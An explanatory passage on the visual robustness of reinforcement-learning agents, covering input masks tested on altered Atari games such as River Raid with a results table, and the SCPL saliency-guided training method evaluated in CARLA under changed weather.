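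Removing more detail didn't always help. In the version of Pong where the opponent stops moving, agents with object masks scored 20, while agents with the other three masks scored between 8 and 12. Scores for the binary-mask agents ranged from −2 to 20, so the differences between masks may partly be chance. Hiding the background doesn't protect an agent when objects behave differently. For example, scores in Freeway dropped a lot when the cars' movement changed.

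The test most relevant to driving used River Raid, a game in which the player flies along a winding river. The masks hide the riverbanks, and Blüml and colleagues straightened the river after training:

| Input | Ordinary river | Straight river | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 7,849 | 6,689 | −15% |
| Object masks | 7,939 | 2,904 | −63% |
| Binary masks | 8,077 | 2,705 | −67% |
| Class masks | 8,160 | 2,833 | −65% |
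| Planes | 7,954 | 2,932 | −63% |

The masked agents did as well as the others on the ordinary river because they could learn its course by playing. Once the river changed, they couldn't see where it went. A driving agent whose mask kept the other cars but hid the kerbs could likewise memorise one track and crash on a different one.

### Training on the agent's own saliency maps

SCPL, the 2025 method that Sun and colleagues tested in CARLA's changed weather, leaves both the input and the basic network design alone and changes the training. For each frame s, it makes an altered copy s′. It uses guided backpropagation to find the pixels that most affect the value estimate Q in each of the two, and blacks out the rest to get ŝ and ŝ′. It then minimises the average of

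[Q(s) − y]² + [Q(s′) − y]² + λ( [Q(ŝ) − Q(s)]² + [Q(ŝ′) − Q(s′)]² )

Here y is the target for the value estimate, and every Q is evaluated for the same action. The first two terms train Q to match y for both the original frame and its altered copy. The last two penalize changes in Q when only the highlighted pixels remain, and λ sets their weight. Two further parts train the encoder to predict the next state and the reward, and keep the action probabilities similar for both versions of the frame.

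The extra training didn't lower performance in familiar weather, where SCPL drove farther than the other three agents. But each update takes more computation because it needs value estimates for four images and two saliency maps. Sun and colleagues report average gains over leading methods of 69% on CARLA, 39% on the harder robot-manipulation tests, and 14% on simulated movement tasks with distracting video backgrounds.

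The CARLA results compare whole methods, so they don't show how much the saliency terms contribute. SGQN also uses saliency maps to guide training, but only on the original frames. In clear weather it drove about twice as far as SVEA, which has no such guidance, but at wet sunset it drove less than a third as far. Saliency guidance on the original frames therefore isn't enough for robustness. SCPL did much better than both at wet sunset, possibly because it extends the guidance to altered frames or because it also keeps the actions consistent.

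The maps themselves may also be unreliable, since guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised weights. Even a faithful map may show that the agent relies on the wrong pixels. Suppose a CarRacing agent judges its position entirely from green grass. Its map highlights the grass, and its value estimate stays the same when everything else is black, so the last two terms are satisfied. Only the altered copies can discourage this shortcut, and only if they change the colour of the grass.
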